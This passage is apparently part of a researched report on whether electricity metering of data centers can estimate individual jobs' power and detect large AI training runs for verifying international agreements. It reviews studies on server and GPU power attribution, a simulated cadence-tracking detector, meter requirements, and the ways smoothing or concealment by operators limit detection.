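However, the background's fluctuations still grow in watts. The target's own fluctuations are 5 W, while the background's are 10 W with four background jobs and 31 W with 39. Dong and colleagues' limit implies that this growth makes a change in the target harder to recognize, unless the software can predict the background. Averaging alone therefore doesn't explain why the estimates for one job would improve. They might improve because regular daily patterns make the background more predictable, or because the jobs are steady and the network mostly outputs a job's usual power.

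Averaging also depends on the jobs being independent. Websites that serve the same country aren't, because they are busy at the same times of day. If all 39 background jobs rose and fell together, the standard deviation of their total power would be 195 W instead of 31 W.

The 9% error is hard to interpret without the constant guess's error on the same jobs. If a job's power follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 11% of its mean, always guessing the mean would give a normalized error of about 9% without any disaggregation. For a job that switches between 0 and 200 W, the same guess would have an error of 100%, so 9% would be an excellent result. The average over roughly 44,000 jobs could also be low even if errors are large on the few jobs that vary most.

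### What the experiments left out

Guan and colleagues calculated each job's power from its processor and memory use instead of measuring it. This is a reasonable approximation, but it makes the test easier than a real server would be. *Calibrating Microgrid Simulations for Energy-Aware Computing Systems* (2026) notes that workloads with similar utilization can draw different amounts of power because they perform different operations. A formula based on utilization would assign them similar power.

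The experiments also included no AI accelerators, such as GPUs, whose power draw may not be as steady as WattScope requires. *Minos* (2026), which groups GPU workloads by their power use, describes workloads with distinct phases and with spikes above the processor's rated power. It concludes that a single figure, such as average power, is not enough to characterize a whole application. Five-minute readings would smooth out short spikes and the repeating steps of a training run.

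WattScope's reliance on the scheduler is the largest obstacle for an outside verifier. The operator controls the scheduler, and an honest, detailed list of jobs might already show whether the data center is training an AI model. If the operator left a training job off the list, WattScope would have no basis for selecting a model of that job. The job's power could then be attributed to the declared jobs, just as an air fryer's power can be attributed to a heater.

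### Estimating each server's power from a larger meter

In the earlier paper *NIPD*, Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2016) estimated the power of each server in a data center using information from the servers instead of a list of jobs. Their one power meter was on the uninterruptible power supply, the battery-backed equipment that feeds all the racks. They argued that household methods could not work directly in a data center because servers seldom switch on or off and many have identical power ratings.

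Their method uses each server's own reports of how busy its components are. In its simplest form, it assumes that

server power = *w*₁ + *w*₂ × processor use + *w*₃ × memory use + …

where *w*₁ is the server's idle power and the other terms cover disk and network activity. Servers with similar hardware share the same coefficients, so the total power depends on the sum of their processor use, the sum of their memory use and so on. The software chooses the coefficients that best fit the metered total over time.

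For example, suppose ten identical servers each draw 100 W when idle and another 1.5 W for every percentage point of processor use. Together they draw 1,450 W when their processor use adds up to 300 points and 1,750 W when it adds up to 500. The extra 200 points added 300 W, so the software can calculate the 1.5 W per point without a meter on any individual server. It can then estimate that a server at 80% draws 220 W.

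This calculation can't separate the idle power of different types of server, because each type adds a constant and the meter records only their sum. Tang and colleagues solved this much as Hart would have, by switching groups of idle servers off and on and dividing each step in total power by the number of servers switched. Groups of 5 to 20 servers produced visible steps in a total of 65 to 70 kW.

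The test of the method covered 326 servers in 12 racks, with power readings every two seconds. A 2015 version of the method used only a linear formula. The 2016 version could add terms for the square of processor use and for processor use multiplied by memory use. The table gives the average relative error with those two terms included.

| Estimate | Meter used | Average relative error |
|---|---|---|
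| Power of a rack | Whole data center | 2.18% |
| Power of an idle server | Whole data center | 9.61% |
| Power of a server at full load | Whole data center | 7.53% |
| Power of an idle server | One rack | 6.03% |
| Power of a server at full load | One rack | 5.91% |

A meter on a single rack gave better results because its total included less equipment that the formula didn't cover. With the meter that covered more equipment, the software counted wiring losses and the power used by network switches as server power, so its estimates were slightly too high.

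The result for racks is the most reliable, since each rack had a meter to check it against. But errors in the estimates for individual servers can cancel out within a rack. Tang and colleagues couldn't meter individual servers, partly because 14 of them shared four power supplies. They instead compared the estimates for four servers, idle or at full load, with the known idle and peak power of that type of server. Such reference values can come from the manufacturer or from the switching tests. If the idle value came from the switching tests, the check was partly circular, because those tests also supplied the formula's idle power. The accuracy of the server estimates at ordinary, partial loads remains untested.

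Once the software has the coefficients, it estimates each server's power from that server's reports alone. Two servers of the same type with the same reported activity get the same estimate, even if one is running something unusual. If an operator falsified the reports, a verifier might notice that the estimates no longer added up to the metered total, but could not tell which server was responsible.

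### Separating servers by their electrical noise

A newer method needs no reports from the servers. Sen Gupta, Talukder and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Low-Cost Server Level Power Monitoring in Data Centers Using Conducted EMI*, recognized servers by the electrical noise from their power supplies. The noise comes from the power factor correction circuits. These circuits remove the reactive power that Hart relied on, but they create a new signature at much higher frequencies.

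Each circuit switches on and off tens of thousands of times a second, which produces small ripples in the supply voltage. Tiny differences between components make even power supplies of the same model switch at slightly different rates. Six Dell servers switched at between about 69,500 and 70,100 Hz, and four Lenovo servers at between about 65,300 and 67,500 Hz. As power draw rose, a Dell server's switching frequency fell, while a Lenovo server's ripples became stronger.

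Sen Gupta and colleagues put one voltage sensor on the unit that distributed power to all ten servers and took 200,000 readings a second. Their software tracked each server's frequency and used the servers' combined power to learn how the ripples related to watts. Over five days, the average error for each server was less than about 7%.

When a Dell server jumped from idle to full load, the method's estimate took nearly 30 minutes to catch up, so it would miss any rapid, repeating changes in the power draw of a job running on such a server. The estimates for the Lenovo servers responded immediately.

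Larger groups of servers would also be harder to separate. Each Dell server's frequency moved within a band about 80 Hz wide, and with only six servers, some of these bands already overlapped. Sen Gupta and colleagues calculate that up to 200 servers could share one circuit in a large data center. They expect a mixture of manufacturers to limit the overlap, so a room full of identical machines would be the hardest case. They suggest using known similarities between servers' workloads to separate those that still overlap.

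The sensor also has to be inside the building. Transformers block the high-frequency noise, so every separate circuit needs its own sensor, and a meter on the incoming supply would not detect it. Even with a well-placed sensor, the method estimates the power of a server, not of each job running on it.

### Dividing the power of one AI processor

A single GPU can also run several jobs at once. Nvidia's Multi-Instance GPU feature divides a processor into up to seven partitions and reports how busy each one is, but reports power only for the whole processor. Vamja, Ray and colleagues (2025), in *On the Partitioning of GPU Power among Multi-Instances*, tried to divide that total among the partitions of an Nvidia A100.

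Researchers trained models to predict power from measures of activity, such as memory use, and applied them to each partition separately. In one test, two language models answered requests on different partitions. The two predictions added up to much more than the measured total, with an average error of about 40%.

Scaling the predictions removes this discrepancy. If the software predicts 150 W for one partition and 90 W for another, but the jobs together add only 180 W to the idle power, it multiplies both predictions by 0.75 to get 112.5 and 67.5 W. The sum is now correct by design, but the split between the partitions may still be wrong. Vamja and colleagues had no ground truth for individual partitions, so they checked whether the estimate for one job stayed the same when another job started or stopped. The estimates from their original models sometimes shifted, but models they trained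 on each partition's activity while the jobs were running gave steadier ones.

This check is useful, but a job's power may actually change when another job joins it. When Vamja and colleagues ran a 32-bit and a 64-bit calculation together on a GPU, the processor drew much less power than the sum of what was predicted for each alone. The effect was weaker when both jobs used the same kind of number. NILM usually assumes that total power is the sum of separate loads, which was not true for these jobs.

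Jobs on one GPU also share a power limit. *Taming GPU Underutilization via Static Partitioning and Fine-grained CPU Offloading* (2026) found that they can interfere with one another through this limit even when their partitions are otherwise isolated. If their combined demand is too high, the processor slows down, and one job's power then depends partly on the other jobs. Running seven copies of a task at once on the smallest partitions used, on average, 63% of the energy of running them one after another.

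Idle power raises a different problem because there is no single correct way to divide it. An A100 draws about 85 W before it does any work. Vamja and colleagues divided this among the active partitions by size, which is a sensible accounting rule, but a meter could not confirm it.

The models also did badly on workloads they hadn't been trained on. A model trained on language-model inference had its largest errors on matrix multiplication, and the simplest type of model was often wrong by more than 90%. Training on a mixture of workloads gave the lowest errors, so a usable model would need training examples similar to whatever the processor will run.

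Separating the power of jobs that share a GPU matters less for a large training run, which would normally use whole GPUs, so the operator can add up the power readings from the GPUs assigned to the job. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles for Whole-Facility Data Center Infrastructure Planning* (2026) describes WattAMeter, software that works with the scheduler to record power on each machine a job uses. Nvidia's documentation suggests that its GPUs' power readings are accurate to within about 5%, which is better than any of the estimates for individual servers or partitions described here. But the operator controls these records, as it does other telemetry.

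## Can AI training be detected in a facility's total draw?

In simulations, a single meter on a data center's supply can detect a large training run within five minutes if it takes at least two readings a second. The main evidence comes from *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, by Tom Kimpson, Mauricio Baker and Emlyn Graham, who simulated the power draw because facility-scale measurements are proprietary. Their detector looks for a regular fluctuation in power shared by thousands of processors, rather than estimating what each machine draws.

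### The rhythm of a training run

Large training runs are usually synchronous, meaning every processor has to finish a step before any can start the next. The processors draw a lot of power while they compute and less while they wait for the exchange of results to finish. A run's iteration cadence is how often it repeats this cycle, measured in hertz (cycles per second).

Sources disagree about how far the power falls. *EasyRider* (2026), which proposes a new power supply for AI racks, gives a drop of 80% within milliseconds for an Nvidia H100. A drop that large would take a cluster from 35 MW while computing to 7 MW. Ko and Zhu (2025) model a typical drop of about 30% in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*. Part of the difference may come from how much of the exchange overlaps with computing, since power falls only while the processors wait for the exchange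 to finish. Chaudhary, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry*, instead describe the exchange as a brief spike in power. A detector that looks for repetition could work with either drops or spikes.

The cadence also varies. Ko and Zhu chose a value near 1 Hz because reports on grid disturbances had linked AI data centers to oscillations at about that rate. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) reports measured swings that repeat anywhere from once a second to once every tens of seconds. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* mentions communication periods of 25 to 50 milliseconds, or 20 to 40 Hz. A rate of 1 Hz is therefore a reasonable assumption for a simulation, but a detector for real facilities might have to search a much wider range.

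### Why the rhythm survives in the total

Suppose that each of *N* processors fluctuates around its average power with a standard deviation of *s*, and that the correlation between any two of them is *ρ*. The standard deviation of their total power is then

*s* × √(*N* × [1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*])

The total fluctuates by *s*√*N* if the processors fluctuate independently (*ρ* = 0), as with independent cloud jobs, and by *sN* if they move in perfect step (*ρ* = 1). For 10,000 processors that each fluctuate by one unit, the total fluctuates by about 100 units in the first case and 10,000 in the second.

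The table applies the formula to 10,000 processors that each average 500 W and fluctuate by 100 W.

| Correlation between processors | Fluctuation of the total | Share of the 5 MW average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 kW | 0.2% |
| 0.01 | 100 kW | 2% |
| 1 | 1 MW | 20% |

Real processors don't switch at the same instant, but a difference of a few milliseconds hardly matters when the cycle lasts a second. A training run also becomes easier to detect as it grows. Doubling the whole facility, including the run, doubles the run's swing but increases the independent fluctuations around it by only 41%.

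In the middle row, the power draws of inference servers have a correlation of just 0.01, perhaps because a wave of requests reaches many servers at once. That makes the total fluctuate ten times as much as it would if the servers were independent. Such waves could hide a small training run, although they wouldn't normally repeat at a steady rate.

Separate training runs are not synchronized, so their power swings partly cancel. *Phase-Coordinated Model Predictive Control for AI Training Power Smoothing* (2026) examines several jobs whose power draw cycles about once a second. The standard deviation of their total power was 0.93 MW when the jobs were closely aligned and 0.55 MW when they started at random offsets. A site with several runs of similar size would therefore show weaker periodic swings than a site with one large run, but the swings would not disappear.

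### What researchers have measured

Patel and colleagues published early power measurements of language models in the cloud in *POLCA* (2023), covering individual GPUs, servers and whole rows of racks. They wanted to know how many more servers an operator could safely add to the same power supply. As Vercellino, Willard and colleagues explain in *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026), training left only about 3% of the power capacity unused at its peaks, because the processors peaked together. Inference left about 21% even though individual servers also had high peaks, which would be expected if those peaks mostly came at different times.

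Vercellino and colleagues made their own measurements at the National Laboratory of the Rockies (NLR) in Colorado. Each computer, or node, had four H100s, and they recorded its power draw every 0.1 seconds. They fine-tuned a language model with 70 billion parameters on 2 to 16 nodes and trained an image generator on 1 to 16.

For both models, the standard deviation of the total power grew in proportion to the number of nodes. Going from 2 to 16 nodes multiplied it by about eight, whereas it would have grown by a factor of only 2.8 if the nodes had fluctuated independently. This is good evidence that the fluctuations of nodes running the same job add up instead of canceling.

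This growth in standard deviation is weaker evidence that the rhythm of training steps can be detected. The standard deviation covers the whole job, including about three minutes of start-up for the language model and the pauses to evaluate each model's progress. The image generator's power on 16 nodes ranged from about 12 to 48 kW, with especially large swings during evaluation. All the nodes start and pause together, so the standard deviation would grow this way even if individual training steps barely changed the power draw.

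The readings also came from sensors and software estimates inside the machines, so they don't show what a meter on the building's supply would record. NLR's *Dataset of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) publishes the recordings at five or ten readings a second, which is fast enough for other researchers to look for the cadence, though the largest job used only 64 GPUs.

People who run or study larger clusters have described their power draw. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) reports that when one training job uses most of a cluster's GPUs, their power fluctuations add up to substantial swings in the whole data center's draw. Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026) describes large steps in power every few seconds and concludes that inference doesn't create similar patterns.

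Inference power can change as quickly as training power, but for different reasons. *From Servers to Sites* (Wilkins, Kazhamiaka and Rajagopal, 2026) reports that a GPU draws 80 to 90% of its rated power while it processes a prompt and 40 to 60% while it generates the reply. In the paper's measurements of a small language model on an H100, each major change in power coincided with a request starting or finishing. Users determine when requests arrive, so these changes are not synchronized across servers.

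### What facility models add

None of these studies includes a public recording of a whole facility's power during a large training run. Researchers have instead used measurements from individual machines to model entire sites.

Vercellino and colleagues modeled a full year of operation for a 10 MW data center that runs training and fine-tuning jobs and a 1 MW data center for inference. The model works in one-minute steps, so it can't capture a 1 Hz cadence, but its results are more useful for interpreting slow meters. The training facility never drew more than about 7.3 MW, even when every node was busy, because the measured jobs didn't keep the hardware at its rated power. A facility drawing 73% of its capacity may therefore have no free machines.

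*Workload composition smooths aggregate power demand while sustaining short-horizon ramps* (Majumder, Yu and Xie, 2026) models a site where inference shares GPUs with batch jobs such as training. The model uses records of 98,000 batch jobs and 44 million inference requests. Inference has priority, and batch jobs wait in a queue for the remaining capacity.

The site's total power was often steadiest when it ran a mixture of inference and queued jobs, because the queued jobs filled the gaps when inference demand fell. As the share of inference rose from zero to 100%, the variability of the total fell and then rose again. Two quite different mixtures can therefore produce the same variability, so an observer couldn't work out the share of inference from variability alone. On busy sites, however, changes from one 15-minute period to the next were typically largest at intermediate mixtures.

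### A simulated facility and meter

Kimpson, Baker and Graham needed data sampled much more often than these facility models provide, so they generated their own. Their simulated training runs follow Ko and Zhu's model. Each run cycles at its own rate, between 0.5 and 1.5 Hz. The high-power phase takes up 55 to 80% of each cycle, and cycle length varies randomly by about 10%.

They added a slow drift to the cadence because real runs aren't perfectly regular. The slowest processor delays all the others, and an overheating GPU or a congested network can slow a run for tens of seconds to hours.

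Each simulated facility has one main workload and eight small ones. The main workload gets 90% of the AI equipment's peak power. Four small training runs share another 5%, and four fine-tuning runs share the last 5%. In the comparison recordings, inference replaces the main training run and the eight small runs stay. Every simulated facility therefore does some training, and the test is whether its main workload is training or inference.

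Ko and Zhu had no model of inference, so Kimpson, Baker and Graham made one. It combines a steady load with random fluctuations and short bursts for new prompts. They chose large fluctuations so that the inference load would vary more than the training load at the frequencies the detector searches. They also treated all the inference as one system, although fluctuations from independent servers would partly cancel out. Both choices make detection harder than it might be in practice. But the modeled fluctuations have no regular rhythm, which makes detection easier, and nobody has checked this part of the model against measured power.

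The operator does not control the simulated meter, which normally takes 20 readings a second with random errors of about 0.5% of the average reading. The meter can also be set to take fewer readings per second or average them over a longer period. Except in separate tests of filtering, no equipment changes the power signal before it reaches the meter.

### Following a drifting frequency

A simple way to find a rhythm is to calculate how much the power draw fluctuates at each frequency and look for a sharp peak. One such test by Kimpson, Baker and Graham used 51-second stretches of data, which divide the frequencies into bands about 0.02 Hz wide. A perfectly steady rhythm concentrates its fluctuation in one or two bands. If the rhythm drifts between 0.9 and 1.1 Hz, the same fluctuation spreads over about ten bands and the peak can disappear into the background.

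Their main detector follows the peak as it moves. It uses the Viterbi algorithm, a standard method for finding the most probable sequence of states in a hidden Markov model. Here, the hidden state is the current frequency of the cadence instead of whether an appliance is on. The detector works as follows:

1. Divide five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds each.
2. In each frame, measure the strength of the fluctuations at 23 frequencies between about 0.3 and 1.7 Hz, spaced 0.0625 Hz apart.
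3. Take the natural logarithm of each strength divided by the frame's median strength. This contrast is high when one frequency stands out from the rest.
4. Find the path through the frames, with one frequency in each, that has the highest total contrast after subtracting one point for every 0.0625 Hz it moves.
5. Divide the path's score by the number of frames, and flag the recording if the result exceeds a threshold.

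The table gives invented contrasts for four frames in which the cadence gradually speeds up.

| Frame | 0.94 Hz | 1.00 Hz | 1.06 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **3.0** | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 2 | **2.8** | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.4 | **3.1** | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.7 | **2.9** |

The bold path has a total contrast of 11.8, and its two moves reduce its score to 9.8, or 2.45 per frame. Staying at 0.94 Hz throughout gives 1.58 per frame. Random fluctuations also produce high values, but these tend to jump between distant frequencies, so a path that followed them would lose most of its points. In one example from the study, inference scored 0.73, below the threshold of about 0.91.

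### How well the detector worked

Kimpson, Baker and Graham tested 200 five-minute recordings of each kind at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The table compares their tracker with the test for a fixed peak. Drift is the standard deviation of the cadence.

| Drift of the cadence | Tracker | Fixed-peak test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 98% |
| 0.1 Hz | 100% | 59% |
| 0.4 Hz | 100% | 23% |

The tracker still detected 99% of runs at a drift of 0.8 Hz and 96% at 1.5 Hz. An approximately optimal test, which, unlike the tracker, was given the average frequency pattern of each kind of recording, detected every run. The runs the tracker missed were therefore detectable in principle.

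A day has 288 five-minute periods, so even a 1% false-alarm rate means about three false alarms a day at one site. The 1% estimate is also rough, since it amounts to only two of 200 recordings.

Combining many periods gives a more reliable answer. For each period, Kimpson, Baker and Graham calculated *p*, approximately the share of 5,000 simulated non-training recordings that scored at least as high. They converted it to an evidence value of 1/(2√*p*), multiplied the values together as the day went on, and raised an alarm if the product exceeded 1,000. An ordinary period with a *p* of 0.5 multiplies the product by 0.7. A period that scores higher than all 5,000 recordings multiplies it by about 35, so two in a row at the start would raise an alarm.

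This rule raised false alarms on 3 of 2,000 simulated days without a main training run. The rule assumes that false alarms in different periods are independent, which might not hold at a real site. For example, equipment with a steady cycle could cause a high score in every period for weeks.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham also tested deliberate concealment, which reduced detection at a cost to the operator.

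### The meter it needs

The tracker requires a faster meter than most utilities use. It worked well when the meter took at least two readings a second and averaged each over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, detection fell to 33%. Averaging each reading over a full second reduced detection to 32%, even at 20 readings a second, because each average then covers about one complete cycle and the highs and lows cancel out.

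The minimum of two readings a second applies only if the meter doesn't filter out high frequencies. At that rate, a meter can directly represent frequencies only up to 1 Hz, so a cadence of 1.3 Hz appears in its data as a false frequency of 0.7 Hz, which the tracker can still follow. Many meters use a filter to prevent this effect, and Kimpson, Baker and Graham estimate that a meter with a sharp filter would need about 3.4 readings a second.

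A run that repeats every five seconds has a cadence of 0.2 Hz, which is below the range the tracker searches. A multiple of that frequency might still be strong enough to detect, but the study didn't test this. A verifier could extend the search to lower frequencies by using longer frames.

### Smaller runs and other rhythmic loads

The results are for a facility where the main run gets 90% of the workload's peak power. Removing the small background runs made almost no difference. The tracker also detected every run when the main run's share was as low as 20%, but the rest of the power went to the eight smaller training and fine-tuning runs, so the facility was still only doing training.

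In a test more relevant to a mixed site, unrelated work made up half of the load, and three classifiers that combined several features of the power signal detected the training in all 200 recordings. The study has no result for a facility that uses, say, 10% of its processors for training and 90% for inference.

The summation formula suggests that a training run using a tenth of a facility's processors could still be visible. If each processor's draw fluctuated by one unit and 10,000 of 100,000 processors were training in sync, their fluctuations would add up to 10,000 units, while those of the 90,000 independent inference processors would add up to 300. This difference would shrink quickly if the inference processors' fluctuations were even slightly correlated.

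A more basic limitation is that the detector recognizes a rhythm, and other work can have the same one. Kimpson, Baker and Graham tested the three classifiers on five loads that train no model:

- a repeating calculation unrelated to AI
- a power controller that cycles on and off
- inference requests that arrive in regular waves
- a job that calculates changes to a model without applying them
- a job that carries out full training steps and discards the results

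Each classifier flagged at least 97% of the recordings of every load. This was inevitable for the last load, because the simulation generates it in exactly the same way as real training, and no power meter could distinguish two loads that draw power identically.

Ordinary loads matter more in practice because they could lead a verifier to accuse a compliant operator. Inference can be rhythmic too, for example when a company processes a large batch of documents overnight or dedicates a group of servers to reading prompts. Some rhythms come from the hardware. Kimpson, Baker and Graham measured a cycle of 0.31 to 0.45 Hz in the power draw of a real Nvidia A100, caused by the card's own power management. They expect this to be less of a problem at a large site, because the cards' controllers should not be in step.

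They suggest keeping a list of each facility's known rhythms, as physicists do when searching for gravitational waves. A verifier would need site access to compile it. The list also wouldn't help if an agreement allowed small training runs and banned large ones, because detecting a cadence doesn't reveal the size of the run.

Training changed the same A100's draw of about 370 W by only a few watts in each cycle, since a single card doesn't have to wait for others. The detector relies on a large swing that appears only when many processors work together. The researchers didn't have the equipment to measure that swing with an external meter, so the findings depend heavily on the simulation.

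### Cooling, power supplies and smoothing

The supply meter also measures cooling and electrical losses outside the computing equipment, which account for about 9 to 17% of the energy in the facilities that *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* considers. Cooling mostly responds to heat over minutes, so it adds a slowly changing baseline that has little effect at 1 Hz. Pumps, fans and their controllers could still add periodic changes in power.

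Power supplies lose a few percent of the energy as heat, which barely changes the shape of the signal. Their capacitors and batteries affect the shape more because they can absorb fast changes before the meter records them. The same review describes a grid oscillation of about 14.7 Hz in Northern Virginia that investigators traced to a single data center campus. An outside observer can therefore detect a rhythm from a real facility. However, this oscillation was about ten times faster than the cadences the tracker looks for, and the review treats it as a power electronics problem, not a sign of training.

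Kimpson, Baker and Graham tested equipment that suppresses a band of frequencies near the cadence. Removing half of the signal at the center of the band lowered detection by at most two percentage points. Removing 90% or more near the middle of the search range lowered detection to between 45 and 63%.

Operators are also adding equipment to smooth training loads, because large power swings can damage hardware and destabilize the grid. EasyRider uses capacitors, inductors and batteries in each rack to spread sudden changes in power over 30 seconds or more. A simple 30-second average would leave at most about 1% of a swing that repeats every second.

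A weakened signal can still be detectable. If smoothing reduces the fluctuations of training and inference by the same factor, the training cadence stands out from the other fluctuations as clearly as before. Detection then fails only when the remaining signal is smaller than the meter's errors or the fluctuations of unsmoothed equipment, such as cooling. A large enough battery system could make the total draw completely flat, but Kimpson, Baker and Graham didn't simulate this case. They note that a verifier could instead put a meter between the batteries and the processors, or on the batteries, which would have to charge and discharge at the training cadence.

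Operators can also smooth power with software. In the 100 MW-scale cluster, software that steadies the processors' draw completely removed the pulses caused by training, according to the operator. A meter closer to the processors wouldn't detect the pulses either, because they are no longer in the processors' draw. The operator smoothed the draw to protect the grid and its own equipment, so a flat signal isn't evidence that an operator is hiding training or that no training is happening.

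### What slower readings can still show

A training run with a cadence of 1 Hz goes through 900 cycles in 15 minutes, but a 15-minute reading records only their average, so no software can recover the cadence from it. The utility Dominion Energy collects readings from its transformers in Northern Virginia about every four seconds, but the tracker needs them eight times as often.

Slower events may remain visible. Large training runs regularly pause to save their progress, and Uptime Institute describes power falling steeply and then rising sharply tens of seconds later. Readings every few seconds could show these pauses clearly. But if a pause lasted 30 seconds and power fell by 75%, a 15-minute average would be only 2.5% lower than usual.

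One-second readings from several sites might reveal a training run that spans them. Chaudhary and colleagues propose measuring how much of the variation at different substations comes from a single shared pattern. For *N* sites with equal variation and the same correlation *ρ* between every pair, their index is

[1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*] / *N*

For three sites, the method's synchronization measure is 0.33 when they vary independently and 0.87 when their correlation is 0.8. In a simulated power grid with three AI data centers, the method distinguished synchronized periods from normal ones much better than chance. But shared patterns can have other causes, such as cooling systems that respond to the same weather.

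Hourly readings mainly show the daily pattern. At that resolution, *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* compares training to a large, steady industrial load, while inference rises and falls with its users' day and week. The facility models show how a test based on this difference could fail. In Vercellino and colleagues' model, the training site also had a daily pattern, because people submitted more jobs during the day. When either the training or the inference site was very busy, its power stayed nearly flat, close to the maximum.

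In *Non-Conforming Load Pattern Analysis*, Ghosh, Luthra and other engineers at Dominion grouped 46 transformers by the shape and variability of their hourly load on two summer days. One group's load followed the temperature and varied widely, as expected of homes and shops. The other groups had flatter or more irregular loads, which the researchers associated with different kinds of data center. They caution that precise classification isn't feasible, because one transformer can supply several data centers as well as homes. They didn't try to distinguish training from inference.

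The data centers' load also rose and fell with the outdoor temperature in summer, with an average correlation of about 0.9, which the researchers attribute to cooling. In winter the correlation was close to zero. An observer who compared a site's power draw in January and July could therefore mistake a change in cooling for a change in computing.

Hourly readings are better for ruling out a very large run than for confirming one. Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s, which would draw about 11 MW at their rated power, excluding other equipment. A site that never draws more than 5 MW can't be running that many H100s near full power, whatever its load pattern.

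## Which limits of household monitoring carry over to data centers?

Of the six main limits of household monitoring, unknown loads and scarce ground truth are worse in data centers. A better meter can mostly fix coarse sampling. Ambiguous totals and masking matter less if a verifier only wants to detect one large training run. Transfer to new sites probably remains a problem, but nobody has measured how serious it is.

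| Limit | In homes | In data centers |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous totals | Different appliances add up to the same power | Weaker for detecting training, but not for measuring how much computing took place |
| Masking | Fluctuations of large loads hide small ones | Weaker for a large synchronized run, but worse where equipment smooths the power |
| Transfer to new sites | Accuracy usually falls in unseen buildings | Probably holds, but untested |
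| Unknown loads | Software gives a new appliance a familiar name | Worse, because new software can change the load without new equipment |
| Coarse sampling | 15-minute readings blur short events | Holds for ordinary utility meters, but a faster meter largely removes it |
| Scarce ground truth | Few homes have appliance meters | Worse, because operators keep facility measurements private |

### Ambiguous totals and masking

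If 10,000 identical processors are each either idle or busy, their total power shows how many are busy but not which ones. A verifier needs to know what the processors are doing rather than which ones are busy, and training and inference can draw the same average power. The simulated facility detector avoids this problem by looking for a repeating pattern in the power draw and ignoring its level.

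The ambiguity returns if an agreement limits the amount of computing. Baker and colleagues note that an AI chip may perform from below 1% to around 90% of the operations it is theoretically capable of, depending on the job and the quality of the software. A chip's power readings might therefore fit a "menu of options", for example, one number of operations if it was training a model and another if it was running inference. The operator would then have to show the results of one of those options.

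Masking is less of a problem in data centers than in homes because the target is larger. A microwave that runs for five minutes a day uses a tiny part of a home's electricity, while a training run can account for most of a facility's consumption, and the power draw of its processors fluctuates together. Inference servers whose demand rises and falls together could still hide a small run. Batteries and software that smooth the power draw make masking worse, and operators have ordinary commercial reasons to use them.

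### New sites and unknown loads

A neural network for household monitoring learns many thousands of parameters from its training homes, and any of them may be wrong for a new home. The facility detector has only a threshold and a few settings, so less can go wrong when it is used at a new site. But the right threshold depends on the site's power draw when no large training run is under way.

In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham set the threshold with recordings from the same simulation they used for testing. Their 1% false-alarm rate is therefore closer to a household result from a familiar building than from an unseen one. They suggest that a verifier reset the threshold for each facility, using recordings known to contain no training or artificial recordings derived from the observed data. Using real recordings would require a way to confirm that the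 site wasn't training at the time.

Unknown loads are a bigger problem in data centers than in homes. A software update can create a new kind of load overnight in thousands of existing processors, whereas a household gets one when somebody buys an appliance. An agreement that requires operators to declare their work could make unknown loads easier to interpret. It wouldn't make alarms less frequent, but it would make them more useful, because an unfamiliar pattern would be a reason to ask questions even if the verifier couldn't name its cause.

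### Sampling and ground truth

Slow readings lose more information in a data center than in a home, because they erase the regular rise and fall in a training run's power draw. Household researchers often have to accept the meters that utilities have installed, but a verifier could require a faster one. The simulated detector needed only two readings a second.

Ground truth is harder to obtain for data centers. No public dataset appears to combine readings from a data center's supply meter with labels showing when the site was training. The closest may be a dataset from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), described in *Advancing AI Challenges for the United States Department of the Air Force* (2025). It has more than two terabytes of public data, including labeled jobs and detailed GPU measurements, but researchers have to ask the owners for the data from the building management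 system.

Other datasets have only part of what a verifier would need. *LLM-PowerTrace* (2026) provides detailed power recordings of fine-tuning and inference, labeled with each job's settings, but only for individual GPUs. Vercellino and colleagues list several large public records of AI jobs and requests that lack detailed power data, including one from the Shanghai AI Lab with 880,000 jobs over six months. Majumder and colleagues had no power measurements for the inference requests in their facility model, so they used published energy figures. A suitable dataset could exist that these researchers didn't know about, but several groups that could have used one had to simulate or estimate the missing data.

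### Why the precedent may be too pessimistic

Most household researchers attempt full disaggregation, while a verifier may only need to detect one large, regular load. A large training run is more like the Delhi campus's chiller, which a simple household method always detected, than like a microwave.

A training run also lasts much longer than most household events. A 30-day run contains 8,640 five-minute windows, and a verifier doesn't need to detect the run in every one.

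The verifier might also be able to record reference workloads on site. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart propose the following procedure:

1. The operator runs its most common permitted workloads.
2. Inspectors read the code to confirm what is running, and record the chips' power draw and other measurements.
3. The verifier uses these recordings to build a classifier.
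4. The inspectors give up their access to the code, and the verifier checks that later measurements stay close to the recorded ones.
5. If the measurements or the common workloads change substantially, the inspectors review the code again.

This is like training a household method in the building where it will be used, which usually makes the method much more accurate. Scher and Thiergart expect a large share of AI chips to run inference on relatively few kinds of workload, which would limit the number of recordings needed. They rate the method's feasibility as high and estimate it would take less than two years to develop.

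The main drawback is that inspectors would have access to sensitive code. Scher and Thiergart suggest that the inspectors could live at the site and have limited communication with their home country. They also warn that inspectors may struggle to confirm that the code they read is the code that is running.

Verifying some agreements wouldn't require classifying workloads. If an agreement required a facility to temporarily shut down all its AI chips, a very low power draw would be strong evidence of compliance. Scher and Thiergart note that the verifier would also need to know about any generators on site.

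### Why it may be too optimistic

Unlike the families in household datasets, a data center operator that breaks an agreement has a reason to hide its AI training. Scher and Thiergart expect that a well-resourced state could disguise training from a power-based classifier at a modest cost if inspectors never had access to the code. In Kimpson, Baker and Graham's simulation, most attempts at concealment failed, but some disguised runs went undetected through a full day of observation. The method that hid them greatly increased the computing needed to train a small model.

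An operator could also corrupt the reference recordings by secretly training a model while the verifier records the operator's declared work. Kimpson found that the monitor can then learn to accept training, and it raises no false alarms that would reveal the problem.

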